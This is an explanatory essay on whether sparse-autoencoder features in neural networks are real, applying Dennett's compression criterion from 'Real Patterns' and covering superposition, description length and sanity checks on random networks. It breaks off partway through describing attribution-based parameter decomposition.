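# Real patterns and compression: judging whether a neural network feature is real

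## Features, sparse autoencoders and bits

A feature of a neural network is a direction in the network's activation space that researchers propose as a unit of what the network represents, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the original network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. An SAE trained on a large language model can yield millions of directions, many with meanings that a person can state in a few words. It is an open question whether these directions are parts of the network or only a convenient way of talking about it. One approach uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that a pattern in data is real if some description that uses it is shorter than a point-by-point copy. Applying this idea to features requires concepts from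 interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and from information theory, which measures the length of descriptions in bits.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of d numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with d dimensions. In large models, d is in the thousands.

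In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to understand the network by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image network, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

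The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A space with d dimensions can contain only d directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature has one of these directions, then any single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Activating one feature also slightly activates others, but this interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. That is plausible for text, since a sentence about tennis seldom involves DNA or roofing.

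The hypothesis also requires features to combine by addition, and sometimes they do. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. Adding the first two pictures pixel by pixel gives only a blur.

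In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Bricken's team shows with a small calculation that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and inputs that each carry exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. The idea that features are directions is also an approximation. Barez and colleagues list cases where networks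 represent something along curves or across several dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions out of many. The task is then to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x, multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero. The output is a list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, one for each feature, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as

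x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a fixed offset and each dᵢ is a direction of length one. The m directions together are the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors.

An ordinary autoencoder compresses by having a narrow middle, with fewer numbers than the input, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. The middle of an SAE is usually wider than its input, and with no further constraint the SAE could simply copy x through. What prevents this is sparsity. The standard training loss is

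‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, here the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The other term penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the average number of features active at once. But a small change in a strength leaves L0 the same unless the strength crosses zero, so L0 can't guide a method that learns by small adjustments. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm) instead. The directions must have length one because otherwise the SAE could lower this penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction, without becoming any sparser. A common alternative, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. Barez and colleagues report typical values of k from 32 to 150.

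In a two-dimensional example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the features are in superposition, and a negative first coordinate could mean d₂ or d₃. If feature 2 is active with strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73). A simple encoder computes how far x points along each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and sets the negatives to zero, which leaves strengths of (0, 2, 0). The decoder then returns 2d₂, which reconstructs x exactly with one active feature.

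If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87) and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder picks out the right pair, but at half strength, because the two directions point partly against each other. A better search method could find strengths of (1, 1, 0), which rebuild x exactly. Strengths of (3, 3, 2) also rebuild x exactly, since the three directions sum to zero, and only the sparsity requirement rules them out.

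The penalty also makes the learned strengths too small. If both strengths are c, the squared error is (1 − c)² and the penalty is 2λc, and their sum is smallest at c = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the loss is smallest when both strengths are 0.9, although the true strengths are 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and top-k SAEs avoid it.

On real activations, the method often gives results that are easy to interpret. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they subtracted the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This result matters because the SAE was trained only on activations and could have picked up a regularity in the training text that the network does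 not use.

### Bits, codes and programs

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much more likely than the other, a good code can spend less than a bit per answer on average, by using short messages for the long runs of the common answer. The limit is the entropy. For a question whose answer is yes with probability p, it is

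H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Reporting whether a token is in Arabic script, with p = 0.0013, takes an average of about 0.014 bits per token. Yes answers contribute 0.0013 × 9.59, or about 0.0125 bits, to this average, and no answers contribute about 0.0019. One bit therefore covers about 70 tokens. This treats tokens as independent, but Arabic tokens come in runs, and a code that exploited the runs would need even fewer bits. Sparse features take few bits to report because the answer is nearly always no.

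To describe a whole body of data, one can send a message in two parts. The first part states a model, and the second states whatever the model leaves open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of an idealised pendulum. Instead of a long table of positions, it is enough to store the equation of motion and the starting conditions. In symbols, the length of a two-part code is

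L(model) + L(data given the model)

and the principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the model for which this sum is smallest. An elaborate model makes the data cheap to send but is expensive itself, and a trivial model has the opposite fault.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of three directions in the plane, exactly one feature is active at a time and every number takes 8 bits. Sending an activation directly takes two numbers, or 16 bits. With the dictionary, it takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to name the active feature (if all three are equally common) and 8 bits to give its strength, about 9.6 bits in total. But the receiver also needs the dictionary, whose three directions of two numbers each take 48 bits. Sending seven activations therefore takes 112 bits directly and about 115 with the dictionary. From the eighth activation on, the dictionary method takes fewer bits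 in total, and each further activation saves about 6.4 more.

A more general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. It is tiny for a million alternating zeros and ones, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If we fix the programming language before seeing the data, a large saving is very unlikely to be luck, so a short description is evidence of a pattern.

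Kolmogorov complexity is of limited use for measurement, however. No program can compute it for every string. It also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. In practice, researchers choose a family of codes and compare lengths within it. Any code that works gives an upper limit on the complexity, but a shorter code may always exist.

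### Realism and instrumentalism

A realist about features holds that they exist in the network before anyone trains an SAE, and that a dictionary can be right or wrong about them. An instrumentalist holds that features are a useful way to describe the network, and that there is no further fact for a dictionary to get right. The dispute is older than SAEs. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the same disagreement about whether brains really contain representations or whether "representation" is just a convenient word for scientists.

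Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side, comparing features to subatomic particles, which are unseen and have to be posited before they are discovered. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops this position into a theory with predictions. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and argues that economy favours a dictionary of these atoms. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort with the single word "sidewalktree", but to report a tree on its own they would have to add a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. If the theory is right, features from a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five of the larger dictionaries tested, which had up to 131,072 features. This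 is hard to reconcile with the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the recurring features are atoms, since the same method trained on the same data might produce the same artifacts each time.

Instrumentalists can point out that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues. Good reconstruction doesn't prove that features are real either. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could rebuild many words by recombining them, yet a column is not a unit of meaning. Grindrod grants that SAE features, unlike these columns, tend to be interpretable, and counts this in their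 favour. Klindt and colleagues base their own theory on the assumption that there are true variables behind the data, but concede that this is controversial and akin to positing a Platonic reality.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether features are real and declined to answer, though they leaned towards realism. They found an Arabic-script feature in one model and a similar feature in a second model, trained on the same text from a different random start. The activity of the two features correlated at 0.91. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on one training run, but weaker evidence about features in general, since the team chose this one partly because it was easy to analyse.

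The compression test can be applied to one feature at a time, without deciding whether features in general are real. A feature passes if using it shortens the description of the activations, even after counting the bits needed to specify the feature itself. Some features in a dictionary may pass while others fail. A realist can treat a pass as evidence that the feature is a real discovery, and an instrumentalist can at least use the test as a standard for good descriptions.

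Bricken and colleagues looked early on for a measure under which the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. The totals did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. An SAE with hundreds of features active at once and a low reconstruction error could score better than a much sparser one. The team relied instead on a mix of other checks, including looking at the features and judging whether they made sense.

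## Dennett's criterion: a pattern is real if it shortens the description

The compression test comes from a dispute about whether beliefs are real. People predict one another's behaviour very reliably by attributing beliefs and desires, but it is far from obvious that a belief is a thing in the brain. Philosophers tended to think that beliefs must either be as real as viruses or not exist at all. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position in between by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and there may be no matter at it, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them represent real forces. To show that a precise definition isn't enough, Dennett also defines a useless point, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. He proposes that good abstractions, unlike bogus ones, capture patterns,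 so he needs a criterion for when a pattern is real.

### Six frames

Dennett starts with six black-and-white images, which he calls frames. Each has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed all six from a pattern he calls bar code, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, making five black squares with white gaps between them. The program also added noise, at rates from 1% to 50%. At 1% the squares are almost perfect, at 25% they are speckled but easy to see, and at 50% nothing of them is left.

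The crudest way to send a frame to someone who has not seen it is as a bit map, which reports each dot in turn as black or white and takes 900 bits whatever the frame looks like. The alternative is to send the rule for the bar code pattern, followed by a list of the dots that break it.

To estimate the saving, suppose that noise flips each dot independently with probability p, the noise rate. Reporting which dots are flipped then takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. Suppose also that stating the rule and the noise rate takes 40 bits.

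| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total with a 40-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 225 | 730 | 770 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 462 |
| C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 770 |
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 113 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 863 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 940 |

Bar code shortens the description of the first five frames and lengthens that of F. With a 40-bit rule, the saving disappears at a noise rate of about 38%. Frame E is close enough to this limit that a rule longer than 77 bits would make its description longer, though bar code would still easily shorten the description of D. But Dennett treats each frame as a window on a larger body of data, and in a strip ten times as long as E, the rule could be up to about 766 bits long and still shorten the description.

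These estimates also assume an efficient code for the exceptions. Dennett lists their positions, and each position among 900 dots takes about 10 bits. The list is short for D, whose nine exceptions take 90 bits, but it takes 900 bits for B, as many as the bit map, and 2,250 for A. Whether the bar code pattern shortens the description of a frame can therefore depend on how the exceptions are encoded. Dennett counts the pattern as real if any encoding gives a description shorter than the bit map.

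A pattern can be present to different degrees. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, with six images of a checkerboard at increasing levels of noise. Each image takes 65 KB uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

Dennett resists saying that bar code is hidden in frame F. He thinks "indiscernible pattern" sounds like a contradiction for a good reason, since a pattern is by definition something that an observer could in principle recognise. Although a bar-code program produced the frame, bar code fails his test there because it no longer shortens the description.

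### Patterns that nobody has found

Dennett's definition requires only that a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist even if nobody can see it. The squares in frame B are obvious to human eyes, which are good at detecting edges. Writing each group of four bits in the same 900 as a hexadecimal digit hides the squares, because groups of four don't line up with runs of ten. The data and the pattern in them are unchanged. Knowledge also affects which patterns people can see. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both equally hard.

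An example in a recent restatement of the theory, Gładziejewski's *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (2025), happens to illustrate the clause. It compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, it ignores the length of the instruction to repeat and counts one bit for each wrong digit. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 plus 2, and quoting the string takes 16. The second is the shortest of these, at 10 bits. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, so a fourth description needs only 8 bits. On Dennett's definition, that pattern was in the string even though it was not among the candidates.

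Finding a short description proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there isn't, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. Dennett's verdict on frame F holds for codes that treat its noise as truly random. But the noise is pseudo-random, so a short program generated it, and as Dennett notes, anyone who has such a program can reproduce its output exactly. For a large enough frame with 50% noise of this kind, the bar-code rule, the noise program and its starting number would together be much shorter than the bit map.

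### Why a name is not a description

Dennett explains in a footnote that a method of description has to work for every possible frame, so the letter F is not a very short description of the last frame, even if both parties agree to call the frames A to F. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the longest names would need 900 bits. A codebook for only these six frames would cut each message to three bits, but the receiver would first need a copy of the codebook, which takes 5,400 bits if it stores the frames as bit maps.

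The same trick is harder to rule out when the codebook is part of the machine that reads the message. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, describes how to rig a machine so that it compresses any chosen string to a single bit. The machine is a general-purpose computer with the string stored inside it. If the input begins with 1, it prints the stored string, and if the input begins with 0, it drops the 0 and runs the rest as an ordinary program. It can still run every program it could before, but each is now one bit longer. So any finite data will pass the test on some machine, and Dennett doesn't address this problem.

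Petersen suggests using a very small machine as the reference, since it has no room to store long strings. This convention seems reasonable, though it adds to Dennett's definition. It is also consistent with the two-part code, which would count a string stored in the receiver's machine as part of the sender's message.

### Three attitudes to noise

So far every description has had to reproduce the frame exactly. Dennett points out that people often want less, and distinguishes three attitudes. Someone who cares about every dot will describe frame A as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on, which takes about 770 bits under the assumptions above. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not where the noise falls, will describe it as bar code with 25% noise. That takes 40 bits, and it makes A and C instances of the same pattern. Someone who doesn't care about the noise will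 describe it as bar code.

Only the first attitude gives a fair comparison with the bit map, because the receiver can't rebuild the frame from the other two descriptions. If the copy doesn't have to be exact, pure noise also has a short description. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* observes that randomness is highly compressible if one only has to reproduce its statistics, since one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. The phrase "900 coin tosses" is about as short as the rule for bar code, yet it describes a frame with no pattern. Anyone who wants to leave out the exceptions therefore needs a separate standard for how much error is acceptable.

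Dennett's own standard is practical. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot using patterns that differ in complexity and error rate, and he says both can get rich. Which pattern to prefer depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation the user can manage. On Gładziejewski's reading, how well a description captures the data is objective, but the choice among good descriptions depends on the user's goals and limits.

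### The Game of Life

Dennett's other main example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, adds time. Its world is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it can predict every future state with certainty.

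Some arrangements of cells hold together. Three cells in a row become a column of three, then a row again, and so on for ever. A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Gliders aren't part of the rule, and no cell ever moves. But someone who recognises a glider can predict that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells further along, without working out the states in between. The prediction will be wrong if the glider hits stray cells that destroy it.

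The savings are much greater for larger structures. Gliders and other small arrangements can serve as the parts of a working computer, and a computer can play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Predicting the computer's next chess move from the rule alone would require calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew that the computer was playing chess could predict the move by looking for the best one.

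In Dennett's terms, this observer has moved from the physical stance, which predicts cell by cell, to the intentional stance, which predicts from beliefs and goals. The design stance, which predicts from parts and their functions, lies between them. Prediction takes less computation at each step up, but it is also riskier. For example, the chess program may play badly, or debris may drift in and break the machine before the game ends.

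However, the example fits the idea of compression only loosely. The rule and the starting state already reproduce the whole history exactly, so gliders can shorten a complete record only by shortening the description of the starting state. This saving is modest. On a grid of a million cells, listing a glider's five cells takes about 100 bits, while giving its position, direction and phase takes about 24, once the receiver knows what a glider is. The observer mainly saves calculation. Dennett's definition is only about the length of descriptions, but much of the appeal of the chess example comes from the time and effort saved.

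### Between realism and instrumentalism

Dennett uses these examples to place his view of beliefs among those of four other philosophers. Jerry Fodor, the most thorough realist among them, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists in the brain as a pattern of structures written in a language of thought. Irregular behaviour would then be noise on top of a clean process, as it is in the frames.

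Dennett then presents a second set of frames, made in almost the opposite way. The first frame is a blur, with black dots scattered around five evenly spaced centres. To make the others, he repeatedly placed a narrow slit, three dots high, at random on the frame and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like bar code, although no step of the process specified an edge. A careful observer could tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second set are more often slightly out of place, but it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code. Something very like bar code can therefore appear without a bar-code process, just as a bar-code process can leave no bar code behind, as in frame F.

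Paul Churchland accepted a similar explanation of why beliefs look so definite: speech forces a complicated brain state into separate words. But he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that people would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett grants that a fully detailed description of the brain would predict more, but replies that it might be so cumbersome that it would hardly improve on the bit map. Richard Rorty, at the other extreme, thought the pattern exists only in the minds of the people who see it. Dennett objects that this makes talk of beliefs no better than astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

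Donald Davidson's view was closest to Dennett's. Davidson compared rival interpretations of one person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett goes further and allows that two equally good interpretations might make conflicting predictions, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He calls his position mild realism, but at the end of the paper he declines to say whether it is a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, saying that the view itself is clearer than either label.

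### Objections, and Millhouse's alternative

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the concept of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. A centre of gravity depends on definite physical forces, but Dennett doesn't say which physical structures play this role for beliefs.

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues against any criterion. Any data set equals any pattern one likes plus a remainder, so it can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Scientists make use of this by finding several patterns in the same data. In measurements of the height of the sea surface, oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys that differ by as much as 150 metres, which they attribute to uneven gravity, and much smaller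 variations due to tides and currents. McAllister holds that neither Dennett's criteria nor the stricter ones that James Ladyman and Don Ross added can separate real patterns from spurious ones, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

The number of possible divisions doesn't establish this by itself, because for most of them the pattern and the remainder together take more bits than the bit map. Those divisions fail Dennett's test, as bar code does in frame F. The oceanographers' patterns would presumably pass. The example is better evidence that several patterns can be real in the same data, each with a different amount of noise.

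Tyler Millhouse, who made the checkerboards, proposed a stricter criterion in 2021. He objects that it is unclear how far Dennett's account commits anyone to realism. A good description can leave this open. For example, the statement that a pocket calculator multiplies by repeated addition predicts all its answers correctly, whether or not the calculator works that way. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he was a researcher, Millhouse thinks compressibility is not enough because it leaves out the interpretation that data often require. His cautionary example is a brain scan of a dead salmon, which turned up a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective.

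Millhouse judges how real a claimed pattern in a physical system is by the length of the shortest program that faithfully translates the system's states into the pattern's states. The shorter the program, the more real the pattern. In a passage that Geometry Matters quotes, he explains that for a translation to be simple, physical states that count as the same state of the model should resemble one another and differ from those that count as other states. A computer's memory cell allows a simple translation because a single threshold separates the voltages that mean 1 from those that mean 0. For a calculator that really does add repeatedly, a program could read the running totals from a register, but for one that works differently, the program would have to be longer because it would need to calculate the totals itself.

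This gives realists more of what they want, because it concerns the system's inner states as well as its outputs. The problem of the rigged machine remains, since the length of the translating program also depends on the machine that runs it. Millhouse still shares Dennett's aim. In an interview about *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the University of Arizona's new collection on Dennett's paper, he rejects the view that all scientific models are useful fictions and says that information theory can help to explain how we learn about reality from imperfect models.

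### From frames to activations

To apply Dennett's test to a feature, one needs a counterpart for each of its elements.

| In the frames | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| The 900 dots | A set of activation vectors, one for each token |
| The bit map | Every number in every vector, at a fixed precision |
| The rule for bar code | The directions in the dictionary |
| The exceptions | The reconstruction error |
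| The codebook of names | Anything learned from the data that the receiver needs, including the dictionary |
| Listing the noise, stating its rate or ignoring it | Sending the error in full, stating its typical size or leaving it out |

A sparse code also has to specify which features are active on each token and how strongly. Bar code doesn't need this extra information, because the same rule covers the whole frame.

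The bit map is harder to define for activations than for dots, because a dot is either black or white but an activation can have many decimal places. The length of the bit map therefore depends on the precision chosen. A vector of 512 numbers takes 4,096 bits at 8 bits per number and 8,192 at 16. If the extra digits are mostly noise, they make every description longer without adding anything for a feature to explain.

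Under Dennett's criterion, a pattern can be real even if nobody has discovered it, so an SAE's failure to find a feature doesn't show that the feature isn't real. Reading activations one neuron at a time may hide a pattern that is plain along another direction, just as reading frame B in hexadecimal hides its pattern. As with the second set of frames, a feature might shorten the description even though the network has no separate mechanism for it, so meeting the criterion would not prove the kind of realism that Fodor wanted for beliefs.

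Millhouse's criterion requires a short program that reads the feature off the activations, and an SAE's encoder is such a program. In a layer with 512 neurons, the encoder computes a feature's strength from 512 weights and one offset. At 8 bits per number, that takes about 4,100 bits, regardless of the number of tokens. But this shows only that the strength is easy to compute. Calling the feature "Arabic script" requires a second translation, from strengths to a property of the text. The simplest one takes any activity to mean Arabic script. For the feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, that translation is wrong for 19% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

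## Deciding which data the feature must compress

Each of Dennett's frames is a fixed set of 900 dots, so it is clear what a description has to reproduce. With a neural network, the data to compress could be the text the network reads, the activations it computes, its weights (the learned numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next), or its behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. Activations are the natural choice because researchers train SAEs on them, but a feature can shorten the description of one of these without shortening the descriptions of the others.

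Activations are also unusual data because the text and the weights determine them completely. Take a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 67 million weights of 16 bits each. Naming a token takes at most 16 bits, and the weights, spread over 8 billion activation vectors, add about 0.13 bits per vector. Anyone who receives the text and the weights can run the network and compute every activation exactly, so this description takes about 16 bits per vector. The bit map for a layer of 512 numbers takes 4,096 bits per vector, and just naming two active features out of 131,072 takes 33. Features can still pass Dennett's test, which only requires a description shorter than the bit map. But the test makes sense only if the receiver doesn't have both the network and the text, because a receiver who has both needs no more bits to get the activations, and no feature can improve on that.

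### Which text to use

Whether a feature counts as real also depends on the mix of text. Suppose that using an Arabic-script feature saves 8 bits on every token where it is active, after subtracting the bits needed to encode its strength. Suppose also that the only other bits needed are those that report whether the feature is active on each token, which ignores the bits needed to send the feature's direction once. If the feature is active on 0.13% of tokens, it saves an average of 0.0104 bits per token, but reporting whether it is active takes 0.0143 bits per token, so it fails. If it is active on half of the tokens, it saves 4 bits per token and the reporting takes 1 bit, so it passes. The feature starts to pass when it is active on about 1% of tokens.

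Without some restriction, then, one could make many features pass by collecting the right text, and Dennett's definition contains no rule against this. A reasonable rule would be to fix the data before looking for features, and to sample it from text that the network processes in training or in use. The result can depend on which of these two sources is used. For example, if a model trained on general web text is then used to answer customers in Cairo, the Arabic feature could fail on the training text and pass on the text from use. Both results would be correct, because each applies only to a particular layer on a particular kind of text.

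### Giraffes or furriness

A thought experiment from the debate over SAEs shows how a good description of the activations can be a bad description of the network. In it, a network draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture. Nothing in this second half is specific to giraffes. Someone who set the numbers by hand could get a drawing of a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

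An SAE trained on the second half's activations across requests for many different animals might well learn one feature for giraffes, another for elephants and so on, because then only one feature has to be active per drawing. With a larger dictionary, it might add a feature for fat giraffes.

Compression can favour the same answer. Suppose users ask for each of 1,000 animals equally often, the network draws each animal with the same fifty values every time, and each value takes 8 bits. Sending the values takes 400 bits per drawing. Naming the animal takes about 10 bits, once the receiver has a table of every animal's values, which takes 400,000 bits. After about 1,030 drawings, the table and the names together take fewer bits than sending the values each time. On this data, the animals pass Dennett's test and also give a shorter description than the variables the network computes with.

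The result reverses if users ask for animals in every combination of size, furriness and tail, because few drawings then repeat and the table adds more to the description than it saves. It also reverses if the data are the weights, because the second half contains machinery for furriness and none for giraffes. An account of that half with a separate mechanism for each animal would describe the same machinery 1,000 times.

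Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model does many different things, but only a few at a time. A variable for the height of an animal is inactive while the model writes Latin or computer code, so even shared variables are sparse over the data as a whole. And using 1,000 features for animals when fifty would do leaves less of a limited dictionary for everything else. This is plausible for language models, but it means that the features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

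### Networks that have learned nothing

If features can come from the data, one way to find out how many do is to erase everything the network has learned and look for features again. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

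- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

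Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, kept 32 of them active and was trained on 100 million tokens. The team then drew 100 random features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then judged from the description alone whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The randomised models scored far closer to the trained model than to the control. In one model whose weights and embeddings were all random, a feature for the word "vegetables" scored 0.96 and one for "circuit" scored 0.84. Some high scores are doubtful, such as the 0.95 for a feature described as "polite expressions of gratitude", whose listed examples have nothing in common except the letters "cou", as in "couple" and "découvrir". Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

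The trained and randomised models did have different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature that responds only to "vegetables" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models. Only the trained models had features that covered many tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

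Simple algebra explains part of this. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz plus some noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. If the layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z plus transformed noise. The directions change but z stays the same, whether W is trained or random. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, almost any W gives three new directions, one of which is active at a time, and identifying the active one still takes 1.58 bits, so the layer preserves the saving.

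Random networks can also make data more compressible. After the team passed word vectors and pure noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct both with fewer active features at the same accuracy. It is still unclear which effect matters more in full-sized models.

The text, the architecture and the training can each put compressible structure into the activations, and the compression test alone can't distinguish between these sources. A fairer measure of what the network has learned would be the saving on the trained network minus the saving on a randomised copy. That difference still wouldn't show whether the network uses a feature. For example, a trained model presumably uses the word "vegetables", even though a random model passes the same pattern along. To show that a network uses a feature, one has to intervene on it, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic-script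 feature.

The paper's first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, argued that SAEs may offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version softens this claim, attributing the problem to average scores, which hide the difference in abstractness, and stating that SAEs may still capture things in trained models that random ones lack. An informal trial by other researchers on the smallest Pythia model supports the later version. Most of the features they found in the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the features of the trained network looked much better.

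Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the dictionary's directions started out random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where they started. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, descriptions of this version's features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same type. The gap in reconstruction was wider. With another type of SAE, the ordinary version accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations, the constrained version for 79%, and a version whose directions could not move at all for 58%. A compression test would reflect this gap, because the receiver also needs the reconstruction error. It would therefore be harder for an SAE with random directions to pass a compression test than a readability test.

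The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types of SAE tested accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary can therefore make the activations much shorter to describe while most of its features are wrong, even when true features exist.

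### Shortening the description of the mechanism

Some researchers have concluded that the thing to describe briefly is what the network does to its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, called components, that add up to it. The components should also be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Training goes as follows:

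1. Run the network on an input and estimate how much each component contributed to the output, based on how the output would change with small changes to the weights.
2. Add up the components that contributed most, and run the network again with only this sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the first.
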